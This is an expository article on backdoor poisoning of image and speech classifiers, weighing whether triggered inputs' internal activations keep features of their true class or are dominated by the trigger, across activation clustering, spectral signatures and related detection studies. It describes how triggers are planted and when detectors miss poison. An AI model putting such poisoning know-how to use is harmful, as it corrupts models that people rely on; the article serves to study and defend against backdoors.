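# Residual source-class features in the representations of poisoned inputs

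## Poisoned inputs and the layer before the output

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model, usually through its training data. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and pairs them with an answer the attacker chooses. The trained model handles ordinary inputs normally but gives the chosen answer when the trigger appears.

A model's internal representation of a triggered input may retain features of the input's true class, called residual source-class features. For example, a backdoored network can label a triggered picture of a stop sign as a speed limit sign while many of its activations remain those that stop signs usually produce. Experiments since 2018 have often found that triggered inputs are separated in the network's internal representation from genuine members of the class the network assigns them to. It is harder to establish how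 much of that separation comes from leftover features of the true class and how much comes from the trigger itself.

### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets* with an example that later papers reused. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning signs. To poison the data, they copied stop sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limit signs. They then trained the network on the copies and the original images together.

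The resulting network assigned 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square sticker to the speed limit class. The rate was 94.2% with a picture of a bomb in place of the square and 93.7% with a flower. With the yellow square, average accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 90.0% to 89.3%, although accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

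The *source class* is the true class of an input before anyone adds a trigger, here stop signs. The *target class* is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs, here speed limit signs. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the terms this way for its own version of the attack, which put a Post-it-like patch on stop signs cut from video frames taken from a moving car.

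Gu and colleagues changed the labels of the images they poisoned, which makes theirs a *dirty-label* attack. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker alters only inputs that belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. For example, the attacker might add stickers to real speed limit signs and keep the label "speed limit". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), still classifies poisoning schemes by this distinction.

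The usual measure of how well a backdoor works is the *attack success rate*. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as a conditional probability:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test input, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the trained model and t the target class. The condition y ≠ t excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Abbasi and colleagues give a formula without that condition. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% by their formula and 0% with the condition included.

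### From activations to a label

A neural network classifier divides into two parts. The first, the feature extractor, consists of every layer except the last and turns an image into a list of numbers. Each number is the output, or activation, of one artificial neuron, and the whole list is the vector of *penultimate-layer activations*. The second part is a single linear layer, which computes one score per class from that vector:

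score for class k = wₖ · h + bₖ

In this formula, h is the activation vector, wₖ is a list of weights for class k, and bₖ is a constant. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities without changing their order, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

The activation vector is usually much longer than the list of classes. The handwritten-digit network in *BadNets* has 512 activations feeding 10 scores, and the traffic sign network has 4,096 activations in the layer before its class scores. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) states that an input is assigned to class k if and only if the score for k is at least as high as the score for every other class. For the digit network, this rule places nine inequalities on 512 numbers, so many different activation vectors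 can produce the same class.

Some changes to the vector do not even alter the scores, as *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) describes. If a layer has K inputs and a smaller number M of outputs, there is a space of at least K − M dimensions whose vectors the weights turn into zero. Adding any such vector to the activations, however long it is, leaves every score unchanged. In the digit network that space has at least 502 dimensions, so two images can have identical scores and activations that are arbitrarily far apart. A trained network may not use all of this space, and how much it uses has to be measured.

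A small invented network illustrates this. It has three activations. The first responds to the look of a stop sign, the second to the look of a speed limit sign and the third to the sticker. The stop score equals the first activation, and the speed limit score equals the second plus twice the third. The table lists two genuine speed limit signs and one stickered stop sign. The stop sign appears twice, once for each of two feature extractors that could feed the same final layer. When the sticker is present, extractor A keeps the stop-sign features and extractor B drops them.

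| Input | Stop features | Speed limit features | Sticker | Stop score | Speed limit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit sign 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Speed limit sign 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Stickered stop sign, extractor A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stickered stop sign, extractor B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The inputs in every row are labeled "speed limit". The stickered stop sign gets this label despite having no speed limit features, and under extractor A its stop-sign features remain fully intact. The final layer assigns the label because the sticker makes the speed limit score higher than the stop score.

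Real activations are seldom so easy to label, but some neurons do respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic sign network to assign signs with stickers to random wrong classes. In its last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The average activity of the other neurons did not change. This resembles extractor A, but the 4,096-unit layers that lead to the class scores come after this layer, and the stop-sign features could still fade there.

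Iwahana and colleagues address the same point from the defender's side. For each class, they computed the smallest single vector that would move every clean input into that class when added to its activations. In a backdoored network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the vector for the target class correlated strongly with the change the trigger caused. The trigger may therefore add little more than the shift needed to move an input into the target class. However, the calculation assumes the same shift for all inputs, and a shift that is right on average does not show how much of the true class remains in any one image's activations.

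### Measuring the gap

*Separability* is how well activations distinguish poisoned inputs from clean inputs with the same label. Many defences that filter training data depend on it. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, state the assumption that backdoored and genuine target inputs receive the same classification but have activations different enough to separate them. Their experiments show that this can fail. They backdoored speech models that performed several tasks at once, using a 220-millisecond typewriter click as the trigger. The poisoned recordings did not separate directly from the clean ones. The activations grouped first by task-related properties such as the speaker's gender, with the backdoor as a secondary feature.

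Researchers usually examine the penultimate layer, but *Kill it with FIRE*, a 2026 paper on removing backdoor effects while a model runs, cites previous work that found the difference between clean and poisoned inputs can peak at an earlier layer.

One common way to put a number on separation is the *silhouette score*, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987. It takes a set of points already divided into groups. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its own group, and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's silhouette is then

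s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole grouping is the average of s over all points. It runs from −1 to 1. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, a widely used software version, values near 0 indicate overlapping groups, and a negative value generally means that a point sits in the wrong group. A point alone in its group has no companions from which to compute a, and by Rousseeuw's convention, which Sarpe, Pietracaprina and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Distributed Silhouette Approximation*, also follow, its silhouette is 0.

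The two speed limit signs in the table form one group, and the stickered stop sign under extractor A forms the other. The speed limit signs are at distance 1 from each other, so a = 1 for both. The stop sign is about 7.5 from the first and 8.2 from the second, so their silhouettes are (7.5 − 1)/7.5, or about 0.87, and (8.2 − 1)/8.2, or about 0.88. The stop sign's silhouette is 0 because it is alone in its group. The average of the three is 0.58.

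Silhouette scores on real data can be much lower, even where the separation is good. The score measures how compact the groups are relative to the distance between them, so two broad groups can score low and still be easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues reduced the activations of each class to ten dimensions and had an algorithm split them into two clusters. For the images labelled "speed limit", the split identified the poisoned stop signs without error, but the silhouette score was only 0.13, compared with 0.11 for the same class without poison. The score also depends on how the groups were chosen. Chen and colleagues scored the clusters their algorithm found, and an algorithm told to find two clusters will return two whether or not the data contain poison.

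### Two differences at once

A stop sign relabelled as a speed limit sign differs from a real speed limit sign both in showing a stop sign and in having a sticker. In the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe such images from the attacker's side as mislabelled in content and connected to their label only by the trigger. The attack works because the network has little else it can use to predict that label. A gap in the activations is hard to interpret because either difference, or both together, could produce it.

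Two terms distinguish the possible causes. The *source residue* is the part of a triggered input's activations that still depends on its source class, and the *trigger component* is the part due to the trigger. In the invented network, extractor A leaves a source residue of 4 on the stop-sign feature and extractor B leaves none. Yet their silhouette scores are nearly the same, 0.58 under A and 0.57 under B, so someone who saw only the two groups and the score could not tell which extractor had produced them.

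The disagreement in the literature starts from this ambiguity, since a plot with two clean clusters fits two different views. One is that poisoned inputs stay close to their true class, a view associated with activation clustering, the detection method of Chen and colleagues. The other is that the trigger dominates the representation, which is associated with spectral signatures, another detection method from 2018.

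Clean-label poisoning, at least in its simplest form, removes one of the two differences, the source-class features. A real speed limit sign with a sticker and its correct label has the same kind of content as the other speed limit signs, so if its activations differ from theirs, stop-sign features cannot be the reason.

Attackers have reason to keep labels correct, because wrong ones are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to check a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were dirty-label poisons. They found about 20 of the poisons among the 300 or so images that fitted their labels worst. But an attack that only added a trigger to correctly labelled images worked poorly. Even at 25% poisoning, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one target class. The network could already classify those images by their content, so training gave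 it little pressure to learn the trigger.

The content of a triggered image can still affect how the network classifies it. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) reports a clean-label attack on traffic signs that used a faint wave pattern over the whole image as its trigger. When the target was the 50 speed limit sign, the network assigned triggered signs from several other classes to it with fairly high probability. Other speed limit signs were generally the easiest to convert.

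Turner and colleagues solved their problem by making the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used a generative model, a network that produces synthetic images, to blend an image part of the way towards another class. The other made small pixel changes chosen to raise the error of a separately trained classifier. In both cases a person would still agree with the label, but the trigger is no longer the only difference between poisoned and clean images. The added difference is not source residue in the ordinary sense, because the true class of the image is still the target class.

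A clean-label attacker trains the network on speed limit signs with a sticker, but later uses the backdoor by putting the sticker on an input from the source class, such as a stop sign. The activations of that stop sign can again differ from those of a real speed limit sign because of both its stop-sign features and the sticker.

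## The view that poisoned inputs stay close to their true class

Chen and colleagues made the main case for source residue in their 2018 paper on activation clustering. They started from the idea that a backdoored network gives genuine and poisoned inputs the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels a real speed limit sign using features it has learned for speed limits, but it labels a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign using stop-sign features and the sticker together.

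In the paper's closing discussion, Chen and colleagues infer that the activations of a poisoned stop sign should be fairly similar to those of a clean stop sign, and therefore away from those of speed limit signs. The trigger covers only a small part of a poisoned image, so the rest is an ordinary image of its source class. A network with a successful backdoor can also still tell clean stop signs from clean speed limit signs, so the activations of those two classes must differ.

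The second part of the argument is that differences among speed limit signs should leave smaller gaps in the activations, because nothing in training requires the network to tell those signs apart. If both parts hold, the largest division among images labelled "speed limit" should be between poisoned and clean images. Chen and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis to explain why their method had worked so well.

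### How activation clustering works

The method assumes the defender has a suspect training set and no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the whole set, poison included, then runs every example through the network and records the penultimate-layer activations. In the digit experiments, detection improved when Chen and colleagues used this layer alone. They suggested that earlier layers respond to low-level features that only add noise.

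From here on, the defender handles each label separately. Distances become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions, so the defender first reduces each activation vector to ten numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which re-expresses the data as a small set of signals that are as statistically independent as possible. Six or fourteen components gave roughly the same results. The defender then applies two-means clustering, which places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

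The defender must then decide whether either of the two groups is poison. Two clues are the groups' relative sizes and the silhouette score. When 15% of a class was poison, the groups usually held about 15% and 85% of the examples, while clean classes split more evenly, with 30% and 70% as the most uneven split. Chen and colleagues found a third clue, *exclusionary reclassification*, the most reliable. The defender removes one group from the training data, trains a new network on the rest, and uses that network to label the removed examples. The score is l/p, where l is the number of removed examples that receive the label they had in the training set and p is the number that receive the most common other label. If the score is below a threshold, 1 by default, the defender treats the group as poison and takes the most common other label as its source class.

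### Near-perfect separation

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and Chen and colleagues relabelled each triggered digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. With 10% of the data poisoned, two-means clustering on activations correctly separated 99.97% of the images into clean and poisoned. The same procedure on raw pixels was 58.61% accurate, which is worse than calling every image clean. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged, was 99.96% for activations and 15.80% for pixels.

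The pixels contain all of the source content and all of the trigger, so the network must have amplified at least one of them, but the comparison does not show which. The advantage over pixels also shrank when there was a lot of poison. At 33% poison, clustering the raw images reached 90.8% accuracy.

Clustering worked just as well on other data. It identified the stickered stop signs without error at poisoning rates of both 15% and 33%. Chen and colleagues also added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, and clustering again separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error.

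A target class with very mixed content is a harder test of the hypothesis, because two-means might split the clean images among themselves. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, "7+", and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters still separated poison from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. The paper also plots the activations from this experiment on three principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. The poisoned points lie together, close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The clean 7s, 8s and 9s are much less separated from one another, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the shared label.

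This plot is the paper's only direct evidence that poisoned activations lie near their source class. The accuracy figures show that poisoned activations lie apart from the target class, but a strong trigger component would also cause that separation.

### A gap in the reasoning

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, although both are plausible for a small trigger and a well-trained network. The second premise is about clean inputs, which the network must still classify correctly. Training has the opposite effect on triggered inputs, because it rewards the network for scoring the target class above the source class.

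A short calculation shows how far this forces triggered activations to move. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) makes an argument of this kind for a simple linear model. The final layer of a classifier is linear too, so the same algebra applies to its activations. Let h be the activation vector of a clean input from source class s, and h′ the vector of the same input with the trigger. Suppose the network fits both training labels, s for the first and the target class t for the second, with a lead of at least τ over the other class:

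(wₛ − wₜ) · h + (bₛ − bₜ) ≥ τ

(wₜ − wₛ) · h′ + (bₜ − bₛ) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels the constants:

(wₜ − wₛ) · (h′ − h) ≥ 2τ

The change that the trigger causes must therefore cancel the source class's lead and give the target class one. Triggered activations cannot coincide with the clean source activations, because they must lie on the other side of the boundary between the two classes. The inequality does not determine whether the source features remain in the triggered activations.

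The invented network with three activations gives a numerical example of the same point. A clean stop sign has activations (4, 0, 0). Under extractor A, which keeps the stop-sign features, the stickered sign has activations (4, 0, 4). It is at distance 4 from the clean stop sign and about 7.5 and 8.2 from the two speed limit signs, as the hypothesis predicts. Under extractor B, which drops those features, the stickered sign has activations (0, 0, 4). It is about 5.7 from the clean stop sign and 6.4 and 7.2 from the speed limit signs. It is still nearer to its source class even though it has no stop-sign features left, so nearness alone does not establish a source residue.

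### Content and trigger changed together

In the main MNIST experiment, every poisoned image with a given label came from one source class. For example, all the poison labelled 4 consisted of 3s with the trigger pattern in the corner, and no image labelled 4 had a 3 without the trigger or the trigger without a 3. The 99.97% figure would therefore look the same whether the content or the trigger had produced the gap.

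The relabelling scheme also makes the experiment a special case. One trigger served all ten digits, and the correct answer for a triggered image depended on the digit underneath, so the network had to recognise a triggered 3 as a 3 at some stage in order to answer 4. In an attack with a single target class, a network can learn to give the target label whenever the trigger is present. Source features that survived in the experiment's network might therefore not survive in an ordinary backdoored one.

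The "7+" experiment is more informative, because poisoned images from three source classes shared one trigger and one target. The network still had to distinguish clean 4s, 5s and 6s, so poisoned images that kept most of their source features should have formed three groups, each near its own digit. Chen and colleagues describe them as clustered together. The trigger was the most obvious feature the poisoned images shared, so this description fits a large trigger component at least as well as a large source residue.

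The plot cannot show whether poisoned images stay close to their true class. The clean 4s, 5s and 6s all have the same colour, so a reader cannot check whether triggered 4s lie nearest to clean 4s. The plot also shows only three components of a much longer vector, and points that look close in those three may be far apart in the others. The paper reports no distances between the poisoned images and their source classes.

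### What exclusionary reclassification measures

The reclassification results seem to support this view more directly. They show how often the new network assigned the removed group to its source class and how often to the label the attacker had given it. Poison made up 15% of the target class in each data set, except for the warning signs (30%) and the reviews (about 10%).

| Poisoned label | Source of the poison | Assigned to source class | Assigned to poisoned label |
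|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 9 | 90% | 1% |
| Digit 1 | 0 | 98% | 0% |
| Digit 2 | 1 | 98% | 1% |
| Digit 3 | 2 | 94% | 1% |
| Digit 4 | 3 | 92% | 0% |
| Digit 5 | 4 | 97% | 0% |
| Digits 7+ | 4, 5 and 6 | 90% | 5% |
| Speed limit sign | Stop | 45% | 0% |
| Warning sign | Stop and speed limit | 99% | 1% |
| Negative review | Positive | 95% | 5% |

These labels come from a network trained without the removed examples. A network that has never learned to connect a sticker with speed limits will tend to ignore the sticker and label the sign by its other features. High percentages therefore confirm the first premise, that poisoned inputs still look like their source class. They do not show what the original, backdoored network kept in its activations, because the test used that network only to determine which examples the defender removed.

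The speed limit result shows that the old network's activations can separate well even when a new network often fails to recognise the source class. The activations of the same kind of poison had separated from those of genuine speed limit signs without error, yet the new network assigned only 45% of the removed images to the stop class. It assigned none to the speed limit class, so more than half went to the other three kinds of sign. The paper does not include an explanation for this. The reported score of 0.13 also does not quite fit these percentages, since it would require about 6% of the images to keep the speed limit label.

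A repair experiment in the same paper has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues restored the poisoned digits' true labels and continued training the backdoored network. It converged after 14 passes over the repaired examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full data. Error on the mixture of clean and poisoned images fell from about a third to below 2% for each digit. A network that had kept its source features would be quick to repair, but the extra training also changed its weights and could have rebuilt features it had lost.

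### Who repeated the hypothesis, and who tested it

Later papers often repeated this idea as the rationale for activation clustering. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes the software library in which Chen and colleagues released the method, uses nearly the same wording about source features and the trigger. So does *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a paper on backdoors in malware classifiers. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) gives only the more general rationale that poisoned and clean inputs reach similar predictions through different neurons, without mentioning the source class.

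Evidence for the claim about variety within a class is mixed. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters in each MNIST class. The result was one cluster for clean classes and two for poisoned ones, in agreement with Chen and colleagues. But *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that two-means often failed when the poisoned activations were not far from the clean target ones. The algorithm then tended to split the clean images into natural subgroups, and the false alarm rate was high for many attacks, in some cases close to 50%. The success of the "7+" test thus depended on a wide gap between poisoned and clean target activations, which a network does not always produce.

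Fortier and colleagues met this problem in the speech models whose activations grouped by the speaker's gender, and one of their attacks can also serve as a test of source residue. The poison consisted of male voices given the target label, "female". Two-means should have found the poison easily if the triggered recordings had kept their male features at full strength, but it did not. Using four clusters did isolate the poison, so some difference remained. The activations came from the audio encoder, well before the model's output, and may not represent what happens in the layer before a classifier's scores.

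The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports another result that the hypothesis does not predict. Poisoned and clean representations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. Such an image keeps practically all its source content, so if that content accounted for most of the separation, a fainter trigger should have made little difference.

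Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, plotted the activations of two networks trained on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 images. In the network trained on the labels in the usual way, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. In the other, which learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, they lay close to images of their true class. This supports the premise that poisoned inputs resemble their source class, but suggests that training on the false labels moves their activations away from it. According to Huang and colleagues, the alterations also damage the trigger, which would help the second network ignore it.

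Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, reject the hypothesis for ordinary backdoors, which work on inputs of any class. In a backdoored traffic sign network, the representations of triggered images from two source classes overlapped with each other but were separate from those of clean images of the target class. They concluded that the trigger mostly determines the representation. Their plot uses only two principal components, so it has the same weakness as the one by Chen and colleagues.

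*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) supplies the distances that the 2018 paper lacks. Granziol trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and a single target class, then averaged the penultimate-layer activations of each class with and without the trigger. For the nine other classes, the clean averages lay between 5.1 and 6.2 from the clean average of the target class. With the trigger, the distances fell to between 1.1 and 1.8. One class's average started 5.2 from the target average and ended 1.6 from it, so it moved at least 3.6. The same subtraction gives larger minimums for the other eight classes, so every triggered average was at least twice as far from its own class's clean average as from the target's.

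In that network, triggered images did not stay close to their true class. Triggered images that really belonged to the target class were also 1.9 from their clean average, slightly farther than those of any other class were from theirs. Content from another class cannot explain that shift, because these images have none. These distances are averages, however, and a large overall shift could hide traces of the true class in individual images.

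There is evidence that traces of the true class can affect the output. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with triggered images from only one source class. A small patch caused 92% of triggered test images from that class to be classified as the target, but only 54% of those from the remaining classes. With a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, the rates were 91% and 4%. The class scores depend only on the penultimate-layer activations, so triggered inputs that receive different labels must have different activations. In these networks, the trigger had not removed all dependence on the true class, although the patch often changed the label of images from outside the source class too.

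## The view that the trigger dominates the representation

Traces of the true class can affect the output and still be small next to what the trigger adds. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argued that training should make the trigger's contribution large. An ordinary image has many weak clues that together point to its class, while a trigger is a much stronger clue because it predicts the target label on its own. Training strengthens features that predict labels, so the network should amplify the trigger, and the representations of poisoned images should end up far from those of clean ones.

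A poisoned picture of a plane labelled "bird" contains plane features as well as the trigger, and those features favour the label "plane". Training pushes the network to strengthen the trigger component until it outweighs them. The network could also weaken the plane features whenever the trigger is present, but it can fit the label without doing so. On this argument, the trigger component should be large, but the size of the source residue remains open.

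### A single altered pixel

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They put a small mark on images from one class and added the marked images to the training set under the label of another. In one attack the mark was a grey pixel near the bottom right of planes labelled as birds. In another it was a brown pixel in the middle of cars labelled as cats. A network trained on clean data assigned 1.2% of the marked planes to the bird class. With 500 poisoned planes in the training set, the rate rose to 89.8%.

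Tran and colleagues detect poison by looking for the direction in which it spreads out a class's activations. The defender records the activations of all training images with one label, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each image's score is the square of its position along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the expected number of poisons, and trains a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues used activations from the second-to-last block of the network because the method removed the most poison there on average, so their figures describe activations from slightly before the penultimate layer.

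The table gives their measurements for the two single-pixel attacks. Each singular value measures how much the set varies along one direction, with the directions ordered from most to least variable.

| Images with the label | Shift in the average | 1st singular value | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean birds | – | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 6.194 | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
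| Clean cats | – | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 7.343 | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both attacks, the poison seems to have added one new direction of variation. The second and third values with poison are close to the first and second values without it, as if the clean images' variation had moved down one place.

A shift of 6.194 looks small beside these numbers, but it is the shift in the average of the whole set, and most of that set is clean. If poisoned images make up a fraction ε of the set, then

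shift in the average = ε × gap between the poisoned and clean averages

The gap therefore depends on the number of poisons, which the published table does not list. Elsewhere in the paper, Tran and colleagues plot 500 poisoned images against 5,000 clean ones, and mention that 250 poisons were too few to install these two backdoors properly but 500 were enough. With 500 poisons, ε is 500/5,500, or 1/11, and the gap is 11 × 6.194, or about 68. For cars labelled as cats, it is about 81.

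The singular values provide a check on the count. Two groups of n and m vectors whose averages lie a distance d apart must produce a first singular value of at least

d × √(nm / (n + m))

For 5,000 birds and 500 planes with a gap of 68, this minimum is about 1,450, which is compatible with the reported 1,613. With 250 planes, the same shift would imply a gap of about 130 and a minimum of about 2,000. The reported value is below that minimum, which rules out 250 planes.

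A gap of 68 is large for this network. Clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 (1,194 divided by the square root of 5,000) along the direction in which they varied most, so the poisoned planes' average was about four standard deviations from the birds' average. For cars and cats, the gap was between five and six standard deviations.

### Planes are not birds

These figures do not isolate the trigger's effect, because the poisoned images also came from another class. Tran and colleagues did not report the distance between clean planes and clean birds in the same layer. If that distance was also about 68, the same gap could have appeared without the trigger moving the poisoned planes in that layer. Later layers could still have changed their predicted label.

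The paper's other runs allow a better comparison, in which Tran and colleagues repeated each attack with several marks of different shape, colour and position but kept the source class, target class and number of poisons the same. The table shows the runs with 250 poisons for the two pairs of classes above.

| Poison | Attack success rate | Poisoned images the method missed |
|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled as birds | 74.2% | 57 |
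| Planes labelled as birds | 89.5% | 14 |
| Planes labelled as birds | 98.5% | 0 |
| Cars labelled as cats | 83.3% | 24 |
| Cars labelled as cats | 95.1% | 1 |
| Cars labelled as cats | 96.5% | 0 |

The poisoned images were easier to find when the network had learned the trigger better. Plane features alone would not produce this pattern, since the poisoned images showed planes in all three runs. If anything, a weaker response to the trigger should have left them closer to other planes and farther from birds. The comparison therefore suggests that the trigger caused a good part of the separation, but it rests on only a few runs, and the relation was weaker elsewhere. With trucks labelled as birds, one attack succeeded on 87.8% of test images, and the method missed only one poisoned image.

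Tran and colleagues also tested whether the gap would persist in a more varied class. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and poisoned it with marked cars. In eight runs, with four marks and two poisoning rates, the method removed every poisoned car. When they reversed the attack and labelled marked pets as cars, the method missed between zero and six images per run.

The first half of this experiment resembles the "7+" test of Chen and colleagues and is open to the same objection, because cars differ from both cats and dogs even without a mark. The reverse attack comes closer to separating the two causes. Its poison contained two kinds of animal and one kind of mark, and a single direction was enough to find nearly all of it. However, cats and dogs had the same label in this network, so training put little pressure on the network to represent them differently, with or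 without the trigger.

Failures of the method are harder to interpret than its successes, because a small group of images adds little to the total variation even when it lies far from the rest. According to *SPECTRE* (2021), which proposed a more sensitive detector, the method is reliable with about 512 or more poisons. The settings also matter. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) found that the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of their attacks on models of program code.

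### A trigger on images of no class

Removing the source class altogether tests the trigger more directly. Tang and colleagues did this with GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images in 43 classes. They pasted a box-shaped trigger onto 200 images from each of one to ten source classes and labelled them all as class 0. After training, they tested the trigger on signs from the source classes, signs from all classes, and random images that belonged to no class. The table gives the share of triggered images that the network assigned to class 0, averaged over five repetitions. In the second row, all 2,000 poisons came from one class.

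| Source classes | Poisoned images | Source-class signs | Signs from all classes | Images of no class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.6% | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 400 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 83.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 99.4% | 95.8% | 100% |

The last column is the paper's best evidence that the trigger alone is sufficient. Even when every poisoned training image showed the same kind of sign, the network did not need that sign to give the target label. Tang and colleagues concluded that the network recognises the trigger separately from the object in the picture. A useful control would be to test the same random images without the trigger, in case the network tended to assign unfamiliar images to class 0 anyway.

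Several defences depend on the trigger determining the label whatever else is in the image. STRIP lays a suspicious image over a series of other images and checks whether the network's answer becomes less certain. SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that most affects the answer and pastes it onto other images. Both should expose such a trigger, but Tang and colleagues showed that backdoors restricted to chosen source classes can evade them.

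The 54.6% figure fits this view less well. With one source class, the trigger worked on almost every image that belonged to no class but on only about half of the traffic signs. That figure includes the source class, where the trigger nearly always worked, so the rate for the other signs must have been slightly lower. Yang and colleagues call such unintended conversions *collateral damage* and cite earlier work that found high rates of it in dirty-label attacks with a single source class.

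The difference between the two kinds of image suggests that content competed with the trigger. A trigger can be strong enough to determine the label of a blank image but too weak to outweigh a clear sign. Suppose that in the invented stop sign network the sticker added only 3 to the speed limit score, instead of 8. A blank image with the sticker would score 0 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit", so the network would label it "speed limit". A clear stop sign with the same sticker would score 4 for "stop" and keep its correct label.

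The number of source classes mattered more than the number of poisons. Two thousand poisons from one class raised the rate for all signs only to 67.1%, while the same number from ten classes raised it to 95.8%. Even 400 poisons from two classes raised it more than 2,000 from one. As Chen and colleagues proposed, when all the poison shows the same kind of sign, the network can fit it by combining the trigger with features of that sign. This works less well with poison from ten classes, because the trigger is the main thing those images have in common.

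Except in the "pets" runs, Tran and colleagues also took the poison for each attack from one class and measured success on test images from that class. Their success rates of 90% or more therefore measure the same thing as the 99% figures for source-class signs in GTSRB. They do not show whether the trigger would have worked on images from other classes.

In the backdoored network that Tang and colleagues plotted, triggered signs of classes 3 and 5 partly merged but stayed apart from clean signs of class 0. The same three groups were easy to separate in a clean network.

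The partial merging is what one would expect if the trigger had become the main feature of both groups. But a shared label could also have brought them together, because the clean network had learned to give classes 3 and 5 different labels, while the backdoored network had learned to give their triggered versions the same label. The shared label does not as easily explain why the groups stayed apart from class 0, which also had that label. Either the trigger or the remaining sign features could account for that separation. The groups also had not merged completely, so some source-class features may remain.

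### The trigger as a single direction

Later experiments measured the trigger's effect by comparing each image with its own triggered copy. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, used this method on dirty-label attacks with a single target class. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each one, plus an extra vector that it uses for the final classification. For each layer, Karayalçin and colleagues took the activations of an image with the trigger, subtracted those of the same image without it, and averaged the differences over many images:

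r = average of (h′ − h)

Because the content is the same within each pair, r doesn't include a difference between object classes. But it does reflect any source features that the trigger suppresses, so it measures the trigger's whole average effect, not only what the trigger adds.

The researchers then added r to the activations of clean images, at a layer where its effect had risen most sharply. Averaged over 33 networks, 93.7% of the images were then classified as the target class. The clean images still had all their normal features at that layer, so r was strong enough to override them. When the researchers added r only to the extra vector used for classification, the figure was 67.6%.

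They also changed the networks' weights so that the layers could no longer write along this one direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and accuracy on clean images only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor survived only when the trigger was a pattern blended over whole images in CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the data set. These averages cover only networks in which the attack had succeeded at least 90% of the time, so they describe strong backdoors.

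After the change, the networks assigned 64.7% of triggered images to their true class, up from 2.1%. The change affected the network from its first layer onwards and stopped the trigger signal from building up, so the later layers could process the image almost as if it were clean. The result therefore does not establish that the original activations contained a source residue.

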